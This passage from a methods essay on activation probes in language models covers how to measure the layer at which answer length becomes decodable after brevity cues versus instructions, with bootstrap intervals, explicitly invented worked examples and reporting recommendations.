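The chosen layer ranged from 12 to 23 in Llama-3.1-8B, although any two training sets shared six of their seven groups. In Qwen2.5-14B, it ranged from 27 to 45. Using the same layer for every group (layer 17 in Llama) still led to the same conclusions about how well the probes transferred. Because the choice of layer can be unstable even when the score is stable, finding that the best layers for two prompt families differ by several is weak evidence of a shift.

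The overlap between training sets also makes the eight scores depend on one another. Tsatsos warns that an interval that treats them as independent will be too narrow, and that you can't tell from a single dataset by how much.

### The difference in onset and its interval

An onset doesn't require choosing a best layer, but it does require a threshold. For opening w and layer ℓ, let A_w(ℓ) be the probe's AUROC and T_w the AUROC of the better text baseline (the text classifier or the small model). The onset is

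L_w = the first layer from which A_w(ℓ) ≥ T_w + 0.05 at that layer and every later one

If T_w is below 0.5, the researcher uses 0.5 instead. If the curve never passes the threshold, L_w is 33, one more than the last layer, and the paper says how often this happened. Averaging L_w over a family's six openings gives the family's onset, and the difference between cues and instructions is

D = L_instruction − L_cue

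A positive D means that answer length becomes decodable later after instructions. The bootstrap estimates how much D could vary by chance:

1. Draw 400 questions from the original 400 with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Use the same draw for both families.
2. Draw six openings with replacement from each family's six, and keep every combination of the drawn questions and openings.
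3. Keep all copies of a question or opening on the same side of each split, so that no copy is in both training and test data. Refit the probes and text baselines, then recompute D.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the values of D is the interval.

Step 2 lets the interval cover other wordings. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) resampled only examples and states that its intervals don't show how the results would change with other families of prompts. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) resampled secret words and two kinds of prompt at the same time and kept every combination, though not to locate layers.

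Wu and Shi refitted their probes in each of 10,000 resamples of the 70 events. Refitting this way in the brevity experiment could take millions of fits, so a difference-in-means direction is more practical because it requires only averages. It can also be more stable. When Jalal-Kamali computed one such direction from each half of the 100 prompts, the two had a cosine similarity of 0.82, compared with 0.29 for a more elaborate method.

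The bootstrap interval can be too narrow. With only six openings, the bootstrap underestimates the standard deviation due to wording by about 9%. It can also fail for quantities that depend on choosing the best of several options. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) warns that an ordinary bootstrap of the best training run gives degenerate intervals, because it tends to pick the same run each time. The peak layer has the same problem, so a histogram of the layers chosen across resamples is more informative than an interval.

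### Three invented results

All the numbers in these examples are invented. In each, the researcher has trained probes at every second layer.

If the shift is real, the onsets might be layers 6, 8, 8, 8, 8 and 10 for the six cues and 12, 14, 14, 14, 14 and 16 for the six instructions. In this example, the text baseline is 0.61 in both families, and D is 14 − 8 = 6 layers, with an interval of 4 to 8. The onset for "the question begins with How" differs by 0 layers between the families (−1 to 1), and the cues also have the earlier onset in the held-out family test. These results would be good evidence that answer length becomes decodable earlier after these cues. Patching would still be needed to show whether the model starts using the information earlier.

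A shift can also vanish against the text baseline. Suppose the model tends to ignore cues when a question is complicated, so that the question's vocabulary predicts answer length well after a cue and less well after an instruction. These are the average curves:

| Layer | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | Text baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cues | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
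| Instructions | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.62 |

With a fixed threshold of 0.70, the onset is layer 2 for cues and layer 12 for instructions, a difference of 10 layers (7 to 13). To beat the text baseline by 0.05, the probe needs 0.79 for cues and 0.67 for instructions. Both curves reach their respective thresholds at layer 12, so the difference is 0 layers (−2 to 2). In the early layers, the cue probe adds nothing to what the question's words already predict.

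In the uncertain case, the averages match those of the real shift, but the openings disagree:

| Family | Onsets of the six openings | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Cues | 2, 4, 6, 8, 12, 16 | 8 |
| Instructions | 4, 8, 14, 16, 20, 22 | 14 |

The average difference in onset, D, is again 6 layers. Resampling only the questions gives an interval of 4 to 8, which excludes zero, but resampling the openings too gives about −1 to 13, so the researcher can't tell whether instructions in general delay the onset. Adding questions would not help, because the variation among six openings alone gives a margin of error of more than 6 layers. With ten openings per family and the same average difference and spread, the interval would just exclude zero. The interval of −1 to 13 doesn't show that the onsets are equal either, since it also includes a delay of 13 layers.

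### What a paper should report

Readers need enough detail to tell these cases apart:

- the full text of every opening, the exact token the probe reads, and the number of short and long answers for each opening
- the complete layer curves for the probe, with the scores of the text classifier, the small model and the shuffled labels on the same test prompts
- the threshold, when the researcher chose it, and how D changes with other reasonable thresholds
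- the onset for every opening, since an average would hide the disagreement in the uncertain case
- the interval for D, and whether it comes from resampling questions, openings or both
- processing choices, such as how the code handles line breaks and which tokens it drops

Researchers should also report which analyses they planned. Wu and Shi fixed their layers and decision rule before a final run with new simulated respondents. Four families allow six pairwise comparisons, and trying several thresholds for each makes a chance finding more likely. Researchers studying brevity should therefore name their main comparison in advance.

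The conclusion should claim no more than the controls support. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) describes a probe that detected malicious banners on web pages with an AUROC of 0.998. When the researchers compared those banners with gibberish of the same length and appearance, the interval for the AUROC included 0.5. By their rules, a paper with this result may say that the probe distinguishes pages with this kind of attack from clean pages, but not that it detects malicious content. They add that 20 test cases are too few to conclude that the probe ignores content. An equally careful claim about brevity would be that, in this model and at this token, short answers became decodable six layers earlier after these six cues than after these six instructions.
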